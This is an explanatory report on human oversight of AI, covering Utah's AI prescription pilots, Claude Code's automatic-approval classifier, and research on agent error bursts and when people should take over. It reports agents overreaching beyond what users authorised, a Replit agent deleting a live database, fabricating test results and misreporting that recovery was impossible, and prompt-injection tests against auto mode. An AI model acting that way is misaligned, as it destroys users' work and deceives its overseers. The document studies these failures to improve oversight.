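The reply gave a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did little to address the board's concern about renewals without a doctor, which begin in phase two. The protest still had an effect. The office and the board set up a joint working group, and the memo that proposed dropping flecainide cited concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards.

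Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep". She argues, according to TechTarget, that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's founders have said they can tune the system to approve more renewals and hope to add injectable drugs. A retuned system is in effect a new one, so approvals of the old version are weak evidence about it. So far the state has made Doctronic's terms stricter, allowing fewer drugs and requiring more reviews, but the state's wider programme has moved from renewals to first prescriptions within a year.

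A summary of the commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. The limit on consecutive renewals preserves some of those visits. Since the summary's complaint that nobody had planned an independent evaluation, the state has begun one.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

The contract protects Doctronic from the licensing division, but patients can still sue the company. Doctronic also agreed to cover any claims against the state that arise from the pilot. Mello found the contract unclear about the company's responsibility for injuries. The website's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review gives the price of a renewal as $4, so a patient would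 have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

In May, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against the AI's errors or set aside their own money to cover them.

Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office says this doctor is accountable and that the licensing standards that apply to them are unchanged, but under the Doctronic contract the division will not enforce some of those standards against a doctor whose only role is to be named on the prescription. From phase two, that doctor would have formal authority over prescriptions they had not seen before issue. Sparing them discipline for the software's mistakes is fair and keeps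 them out of Elish's "moral crumple zone", but it also makes their name on the bottle less of a guarantee than a patient might think.

It is not settled whether federal law allows the arrangement. The Food and Drug Administration declined to comment in January and said the matter was outside its remit, but ABC News reports that some experts believe Doctronic's software needs the agency's oversight.

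### Later pilots

Utah has since approved other pilots with the same kind of staging.

| Company | What the AI may do | Doctors check before issue | Doctors check all cases afterwards | Later sample | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | 250 prescriptions per group | 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% a month | No figure in the contract |
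| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe acne creams and gels | 100 patients | 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares Legion's terms with Doctronic's. Legion's cover a narrower set of drugs, for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Its software must hand over to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement would fail Legion's first test. But the test is not very exact, since an AI with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would still pass by luck about one time in eight.

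Nolla's app, which opened to patients in October 2026, goes further by issuing first prescriptions. Patients scan their faces, and the software grades the acne and chooses among eight treatments (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). Even after a hundred cases without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent. That risk is easier to accept for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling than for drugs that prevent strokes. Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved the app, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

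Two more companies joined in October. August AI would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness would offer virtual pelvic floor therapy. Both need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

For pilots such as Nolla's, in which the AI can begin a treatment, the state also requires the company to report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours. Doctors then resume checking every case. As in breast screening, this works only if enough doctors are still available, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes that AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients.

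## AI coding agents: from approving each action to automatic approval

Utah's contract sets out when doctors may stop checking each prescription renewal, but the company that makes an AI coding agent chooses the default setting for approving its actions, which users can keep or change. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers to its agent, Claude Code, from users approving actions one by one to an automatic check deciding which actions go ahead.

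### What an approval prompt asks

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, changing them and running commands. If a user asks it to fix a faulty login page, it might search the program's files, edit two of them, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

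Approval prompts mostly concern how the agent does the work. A prompt shows one proposed action, such as a command that deletes a folder, and the user answers yes or no. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls purposefully conservative. To answer well, a user has to know what the action will do on that computer, whether the task calls for it and whether it can be undone. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Many developers stop paying attention to what they approve, and this *approval fatigue* makes automation bias more likely.

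### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

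Automatic approval and interruptions can both become more common because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt to stop it. Suppose users interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when approval is automatic. If the share of turns with automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent, interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent of all turns, even though nobody has become more watchful in either mode. The increase comes from users moving from approving each action (being "in the loop") to supervising the agent and interrupting when necessary (being "on the loop").

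Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these interruptions steered the work rather than prevented damage. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users did not interrupt in more than 90 per cent of turns.

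The figures also do not show that experience teaches people when automatic approval is safe. They cover people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was using the agent several times a day and may have differed from casual users from the start. People may also delegate more just because they have done so before. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, showed 56 people a series of AI answers to questions about videos and asked how far they would delegate a similar task. The odds that they chose a higher level of delegation rose by about 22 per cent with each further answer, after adjusting for how much they said they trusted the AI. The study was small, did not involve coding and could not separate the effect of growing familiarity from that of fatigue.

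### How the automatic check works

Anthropic introduced the check, called *auto mode*, as an option in March 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in it from 14 August. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, it was the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can switch back during a session, and an organisation's administrators can turn it off.

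Auto mode allows, without review, actions that only read information. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their code and can reverse a change. Most other actions, including most commands, go to a *classifier*, a second AI model that compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed at systems outside the user's own.

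When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to use a role with full control of the account.

Users keep formal authority over the session, but the classifier has real authority over many of the steps. According to the documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic called such pauses an important kind of oversight.

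### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic justified the new default by comparing the classifier with people responding to approval prompts. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

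The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate the share of dangerous commands stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the classifier, or by neither.

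| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

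In real use, people approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. As with the bank's loan clerk, a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they engage when asked about the direction of the work. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they spotted a danger.

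Without a classifier, actions often ran with no review at all. By June 2026, almost half of active terminal users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, even an imperfect classifier adds a safeguard.

### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic was studying its own product and benefits when customers use it more. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more sets of code changes for review. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. An engineer working on a company's live database might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Part of the drop from 17 to 5 per cent may come from differences between testers, if those who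 clicked fastest were the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only habitual clicking. It had no comparison group of people who saw prompts only for rare, serious actions, or whose job was to review each command carefully. It therefore shows that asking people to approve every action works badly, but not that people cannot judge whether a command is dangerous.

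Anthropic's evidence from real sessions has a different weakness. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures don't show which mode had more harm overall, because the systems may have flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones, the flagged sessions would include about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automatic ones. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

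Simon Willison, a developer who often writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that auto mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. His solution is to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

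### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic had published less flattering figures when it launched auto mode in March 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Auto mode's classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

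These figures reflect a choice between missing overreaching actions and blocking ordinary ones. The classifier works in two stages, and the first errs towards blocking. On its own, it would miss 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions but block 8.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first flags, which removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through a larger share of the overreaching actions.

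If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten dangerous ones, the second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. After a needless block, the agent usually has to make one more attempt, so the tradeoff is reasonable if the extra dangerous action deletes a test file but poor if it deletes a customer database.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to tidy up work has not necessarily agreed to let it erase the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. When it made auto mode the default, it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

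### Independent tests

Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately vague instructions for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). Each environment also contained similar items that the user had not authorised the agent to touch. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted.

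| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed (%) | Harmless actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: obvious dangers shown to testers | 11 | Not reported |
| Anthropic: real overreach and ordinary work | 17 | 0.4 |
| Ji and colleagues: vague requests, all actions | 81 | 19.8 |
| Ji and colleagues: vague requests, only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3 | 31.9 |

Part of the 81 per cent arises because auto mode is designed to let edits inside a project through without review. But the classifier also missed most of the unsafe actions it did review. Ji and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested an earlier version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the systems it protects. Even so, the error rate in these tests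 depended heavily on how clear the request was. When a user names the exact job to cancel, the classifier can compare the action with the request.

A later test at Singapore Management University found a modest benefit from auto mode. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 682 tasks in which the obvious way to carry out a reasonable request, or an instruction hidden in the project, could cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode and 19.7 per cent with no approval. However, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with auto mode, 44.0 per cent compared with 57.4 per cent with no approval. The comparison is rough because the two arrangements ran the agent in different software and neither the agent nor the classifier was an Anthropic model.

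Wu and colleagues suggest that the classifier's main problem is that it has too little information. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, so the command's text is not enough to tell whether it is safe. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment, records what changes and gives that record to a second model, which either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Inside Claude Code, Caper reduced the share of tasks with harm from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent.

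Seeing the effects also reduced needless blocks. In tasks where the command was harmless, a reviewing model blocked 61.8 per cent without a record of the effects and 1.0 per cent with one. However, the system cannot undo anything that leaves the sealed environment, such as a message sent to another computer.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

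### What other companies and users do

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which it can act without asking. When it needs to go outside, for example to reach the internet, a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews the request. The paper calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

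In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so three reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. In tests on artificial cases of overreach, the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer does not guarantee security and should not be relied on to catch a model deliberately hiding its aims.

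Other designers require a person's approval for particular actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run large computations. An agent can make edits in the user's own project folders without approval, but it must ask before it submits a computation, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The platform also has an autopilot setting that removes confirmation.

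Some of Anthropic's customers make similar exceptions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who goes back to checking each command when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are not representative, but their exceptions match Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes.

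### Stating reasons, or reviewing plans and outcomes

Another response to approval fatigue is to make people think harder before they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. They propose that the software show users questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Users could also record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would make them less likely to accept it without thinking and would leave a record for others to check.

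Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training may reward agents for sounding confident. This could happen if a company treats approvals as a sign of good work and tired users approve whatever sounds confident. Users would reduce that risk by considering their approvals more carefully.

The proposal draws on research into other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test it on coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Writing reasons also takes time. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 100 prompts a day would take 33 minutes, and people would probably soon start pasting in the same sentence. Written reasons are therefore practical only for a few serious actions. If an automatic reviewer referred three of every 10,000 actions to a person, as in OpenAI's illustration, thinking about each for a minute would take three minutes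 in total.

Stating reasons cannot help with actions that never reach the user, including dangerous ones that a classifier wrongly allows. Reviewing plans and outcomes can help with some of these. Approving a plan lets users decide what the agent should do, and they already make most of those decisions. But a plan may leave out a harmful command. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

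Outcomes are harder to misread than approvals. Users can inspect all the changes together, run tests and count how often they have to undo the agent's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking these reversals alongside approvals, because reviewers with a long queue may approve familiar actions quickly. If approvals and reversals both rise, the agent should not get more authority. The guide also advises extending authority one type of action at a time, since hundreds of successful restarts of a service do not show that an agent can safely replace passwords. Utah similarly requires each group of medicines to qualify separately.

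Reviewing outcomes comes too late when nobody can undo the action. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed the agent its changes after each command and left it to reverse them. Harm occurred in 21.2 per cent of tasks, slightly more than with no approval. They note that nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it. Irreversible actions seem to be rare, however. In its February study, Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public programming interface as irreversible. With so few, written reasons are feasible for many of them, and users can review plans and outcomes for the rest.

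Employers could plant errors, like those suggested for the bank's loan clerk, to test whether writing down reasons improves employees' judgement. They could ask only some employees to give reasons and compare how many of the errors each group catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, and would give people who miss an error a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge employees' performance.

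## Speed against variability: when to take work back from an AI

A coding agent that no longer waits for approval gets more done in a day. If its error rate stays the same, it also makes more errors for people to find and fix. Whether people can keep up depends on the average number of errors and on how unevenly they arrive. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its AI makes errors in bursts, and when a burst justifies taking the work back.

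### Four kinds of variability

Decisions can vary between the people who make them, between repeated runs of one model, between retrained versions of that model, and over time, and each kind of variation has a different remedy.

People can disagree about the same file. In Utah's prescription pilot, a second doctor approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first doctor had not accepted. For those patients, approval depended on which doctor read the request. A second opinion exposes such disagreements, but it takes a second doctor's time.

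A language model can also give different answers to the same request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had 15 models attempt each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of general research and file handling and one that simulates an airline's customer service. On each task, they score the consistency of the outcome as

(2p − 1)²,

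where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

Suppose two agents each complete 60 per cent of their tasks. A steady agent always completes the same six tasks out of ten and scores 1 for consistency. An erratic agent has a 60 per cent chance of completing each task and scores 0.04. A company can give the steady agent its six tasks and keep the other four, but it cannot divide the work this way with the erratic agent, which may fail at any of the ten.

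Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was modest even in recent models, and that two years of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 79.5 per cent on one benchmark and 62.8 per cent on another. Its overall consistency, which covers the steps taken and resources used as well as outcomes, was 0.84 and 0.61 respectively. The study used only one software setup per benchmark, and its newest models date from mid-2026.

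Longer work makes errors more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is error from making the same mistake every time, and variance is error from answers that differ between runs. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions. It also made up a larger share in longer attempts than in shorter ones at the same question, although accuracy was similar in both groups.

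Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If an error of 0.40 consists of 0.10 from bias and 0.30 from variance, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.075 and the error to 0.175. Averaging more answers would reduce the error further, but never below 0.10. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with one model on science questions, but noted that averaging is impractical for actions in the world. For example, an agent cannot send a payment four times and average the results.

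Both studies reran fixed models, so their figures do not cover differences between retrained versions. Google's cooling controller gives a rough idea of how large those differences can be, because its energy savings more than doubled over nine months of retraining. A test of the launch version would have predicted the later version's performance poorly. An organisation can deal with this by testing each version before letting it make decisions.

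Variability over time is harder to handle, because it can appear in a system that has passed every test. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, studied records of coding agents at work. In the 78 sessions they set aside for testing, the agents made 52 errors. Of these sessions, 49 had no errors, 21 had one and eight had several. Those eight sessions, a tenth of the total, contained 60 per cent of the errors. If the errors had fallen at random, about 11 sessions would have had several, averaging 2.2 errors each instead of 3.9.

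### How bursts overwhelm a reviewer

Suppose an AI makes two errors a day on average, and a reviewer can fix three a day. Any error still unfixed at the end of the day reaches a customer. If the errors arrive independently, the chance of n errors in a day is

P(n) = e⁻² × 2ⁿ / n!

The reviewer falls behind only on days with four or more errors, about one day in seven. The average number of errors left unfixed is the sum of (n − 3) × P(n) for n ≥ 4, where P(n) is the probability of n errors in a day. This comes to about 0.2 a day.

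Now suppose the errors come in batches of ten on one day in five. The average is still two a day, but the reviewer fixes three of each batch and leaves seven, an average of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 uncorrected errors a day.

| Errors the reviewer can fix in a day | Left unfixed per day, independent errors | Left unfixed per day, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
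| 9 | Less than 0.001 | 0.2 |

If errors came in batches, the organisation would need three times the capacity to do as well as one reviewer does with independent errors, and that capacity would be idle four days out of five.

Extra speed also uses up the capacity to fix errors, even when errors don't come in bursts. Business customers using Claude Code's auto mode made about a quarter more code changes. If independent errors rose by the same proportion, the average would go from 2 to 2.5 a day, and the average number left unfixed would almost double, from 0.22 to 0.41 a day.

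Instead of hiring more reviewers, the organisation could stop the AI when errors start to accumulate. Suppose the errors in a batch come one after another, and someone takes the work back after the fourth. The reviewer then leaves one error unfixed instead of seven, and the daily average of unfixed errors falls from 1.4 to 0.2. But if errors are independent, the same rule stops the AI on one day in seven, when another error is no more likely than usual. The rule is much more useful when recent errors make further errors more likely.

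### Does one error predict the next?

Some well-known failures followed earlier warnings. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Yan and colleagues point out that the agent had fabricated data and test results before the deletion.

To test whether such warnings are useful in general, they examined 163 sessions from five software projects. They counted an *action error* when an agent tried something invalid and a *state error* when it made a false claim about the project. In one session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong folder although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it wrongly reported that a setup step was missing.

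Two statistical models were fitted to 85 of the sessions and tested on the other 78. Both used the project, the type of AI and the time since the session began, but only one also used the session's earlier errors. That model was better at predicting when errors would happen, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90 per cent interval 3.0 to 17.6), or an average of about 21 per cent higher likelihood per error over the 52 errors. Error history also improved predictions in a second dataset of 950 agent runs, which had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

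This evidence is suggestive but limited. Only 23 of the 52 errors followed another error in the same session, and for one of the five projects, using the history made predictions slightly worse. On an earlier test set of 26 sessions, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had also explored the data before they chose the larger test set.

A hard task may produce several unrelated errors, so better prediction does not show that one error causes the next. This hardly matters for an alarm, because a burst of errors is a warning either way, but the cause affects what people should do next. If a false claim is misleading the agent, correcting it prevents further errors. If the task is too hard, the agent will soon make another mistake even after a correction, and someone more capable has to do the work.

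Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting errors in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. The effect did not appear in the tested models that reason before answering, so it is less certain that earlier errors cause later ones in agents built on such models.

### The switching model

Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model in which errors do cause more errors, and used it to study when a person should take over. With a single type of error whose effect fades steadily, the rate of new errors at time t is

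λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × Σ a · exp(−b(t − s)),

where the sum runs over the times s of all earlier errors. Here μ is the background rate, a is how much each error adds to the rate, and b is how quickly that addition fades. The checking effort, e, runs from 0 to 1. The full model has separate rates for action and state errors, and each type can raise the rate of the other.

Suppose the background rate is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises the rate by 0.5, an increase that then halves every hour. Just after a first error the rate is 0.6, and an hour later, if there have been no more errors, it is 0.35. Each error leads directly to 0.72 more on average, and those lead to others, so the average burst contains 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … = 3.6 errors. With a checking effort of 0.8, each error leads directly to only 0.14 more on average, and the average burst shrinks to 1.2. Checking cannot prevent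 the error that starts a burst, because it does not change the background rate.

The project is always in one of two regimes. In the human-directed regime, a person chooses what to do and how much effort to spend on checking, but the AI still makes suggestions, so errors continue. In the autonomous regime, an AI whose policy never changes does the work with almost no checking. In the simulations, human direction has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time, compared with 1.5 for autonomous work, and checking adds to the cost.

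Each handover carries a penalty of 0.2, which discourages switching after every error. The supervisor controls how likely a handover is, but not its exact moment. At a rate of two an hour, the average wait is half an hour. The model therefore describes how to allocate a supervisor's time, and Yan and colleagues note that a critical incident may require an immediate override.

The supervisor tries to maximise a score that rises with progress and final quality, and falls with operating costs, handover costs and volatility, meaning large swings in the project's quality.

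### What the simulations found

The researchers trained a switching policy by reinforcement learning on simulated projects. Each error adds 1 to every counter in a set, and the counters then decay at different speeds, so older errors count for less. The policy receives the counters and the project's quality as inputs, but not the true error rate.

The policy was tested on 4,096 simulated projects that began with the AI in control and 4,096 that began with a person in control. Higher scores are better, which here means scores closer to zero.

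| Policy | Score, AI in control at the start | Score, person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |
| Switching, without the fading memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switching, with the fading memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Constant human control gave the highest final quality and the lowest volatility, but also the highest operating cost. Constant autonomy had the opposite results. The switching policy fell between them on all three measures and had a better overall score than either. It achieved about 93 per cent of the improvement over constant autonomy that would be possible with full information, and about 75 per cent of the possible improvement over constant human control.

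The fading memory was essential when a person started in control. Without it, the switching policy did worse than never switching, even though it still had the total number of errors. That total does not show whether five errors all happened in the last hour or were spread over the whole project.

How much work the best policy under this score gave to people depended on the assumptions. With the AI in control at the start, people directed the project 46 per cent of the time. That share fell to 1 per cent when each error's effect on later ones was halved, and rose to 74 per cent when that effect was 50 per cent stronger. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 per cent of its normal level cut the share from 76 to 14 per cent and raised the average number of errors per project from 5.1 to 6.2.

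Doubling the handover fee made whoever started in control more likely to stay in control. At the normal fee, people were in control 58 per cent of the time in projects they had started and 46 per cent in those the AI had started. At the doubled fee, the figures were 82 and 43 per cent. The choice of who starts therefore matters more when handovers are expensive.

### Where the model may fail in practice

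The researchers tested the policy only on synthetic projects, which is the main limit of the work. The coding-agent records support the idea that errors cluster, but the researchers assumed how much checking helps, how quickly an error's effect fades and all the costs. The scores have no natural unit, so a gain of 4.5 points cannot be converted into money or prevented harm. The fading memory did not improve two other learning methods they tried, so its benefit may depend on how the policy is trained.

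The simulated supervisor also learns of every error as it happens, which real reviewers often do not. If the reviewer in the earlier example finds the day's errors only in the evening, nobody can stop the AI after the fourth error. Yan and colleagues expect that delays could make sustained supervision more valuable, because errors pile up before anyone reacts, but they did not model this. Using recent errors to decide when to switch therefore works best where feedback is fast, such as for code with good automatic tests.

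In the model, a person is also fully effective as soon as they take over, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators first needed time to get a sense of the process. The handover fee could represent some of that time, but not poor decisions made just after the handover. Checking also has no effect on how serious each error is, so the model leaves out a reviewer who cannot prevent an error but can limit the damage.

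Some tools already use simpler switching rules. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. An organisation could set its own threshold by counting how often, in its past records, a second or third error soon followed a first. It would also need a rule for handing work back, such as a set period without errors. In the simulations, the policy returned work to the AI more readily as the effect of past errors faded.

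### When consistency does harm

A more consistent system is not always better. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues also note that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas on every run.

A more serious problem arises when many organisations use the same model, because they all make the same errors. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of reliable borrowers. If they use the same model with the same data, all three refuse the same 20 per cent. Each bank's accuracy is the same in both cases, so no bank would see the difference in its own records.

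Shared errors also weaken checks within one organisation. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers AI systems that write software and others that look for its flaws. If b is the chance that the writer makes a flaw in a given task and t the chance that the checker misses it, the share of tasks in which a flaw escapes is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is the average over all tasks. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the tasks that are hard for the writer are also hard for the checker.

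Suppose the writer introduces a flaw in 10 per cent of tasks and the checker misses 20 per cent of flaws on average. If the tasks that are hard for the writer are no harder than others for the checker, flaws escape in 2 per cent of tasks. Now suppose one task in ten is hard for both the writer and the checker. On those tasks the writer introduces a flaw 55 per cent of the time and the checker misses it 65 per cent of the time. On the rest the figures are 5 and 15 per cent. The averages have not changed, but flaws now escape in 4.25 per cent of tasks, more than twice as many.

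Ghanem reviews evidence that such overlap is common. In a classic experiment, 27 programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, and two studies in 2026 found substantial shared failures among coding agents. Other research found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Buying the checker from a different company may not help much if both models learned from the same public code. Ghanem's broader claim, that systems that write, defend and attack software will fail together if they share a model, is still a hypothesis.

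A person may be a more independent checker than a second model. Rastogi and colleagues point out that people draw on a lifetime of varied experience, while a model typically learns from many examples of one task with limited information about each. People's biases may therefore sometimes offset a model's. However, a person who reads the model's answer before forming their own loses some of that independence.

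Some people see variation between human decision-makers, and between institutions, as another chance at a good result. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports this view from five workshops in late 2019, in which 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States discussed AI decisions about jobs, credit, policing and strokes. One American had called a credit card company at 11 and again at 1, and received two different answers. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same AI, a thousand applications would all be refused.

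Participants also wanted to be able to ask for an exception, for example after a child's accident had left a family with large medical bills. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability". An AI that gives different answers on different runs does not provide it, because a second run may change the answer without anyone considering the bills. A few participants preferred a less accurate system in some situations, because they thought its decisions would be easier to overturn.

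The workshops show what some people value, but not how common those views are. The groups were small, the scenarios were hypothetical, and participants assumed that an AI would be consistent, an assumption that Rabanser and colleagues' results put in doubt. Variation between officials can also allow favouritism and bias, as Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge.

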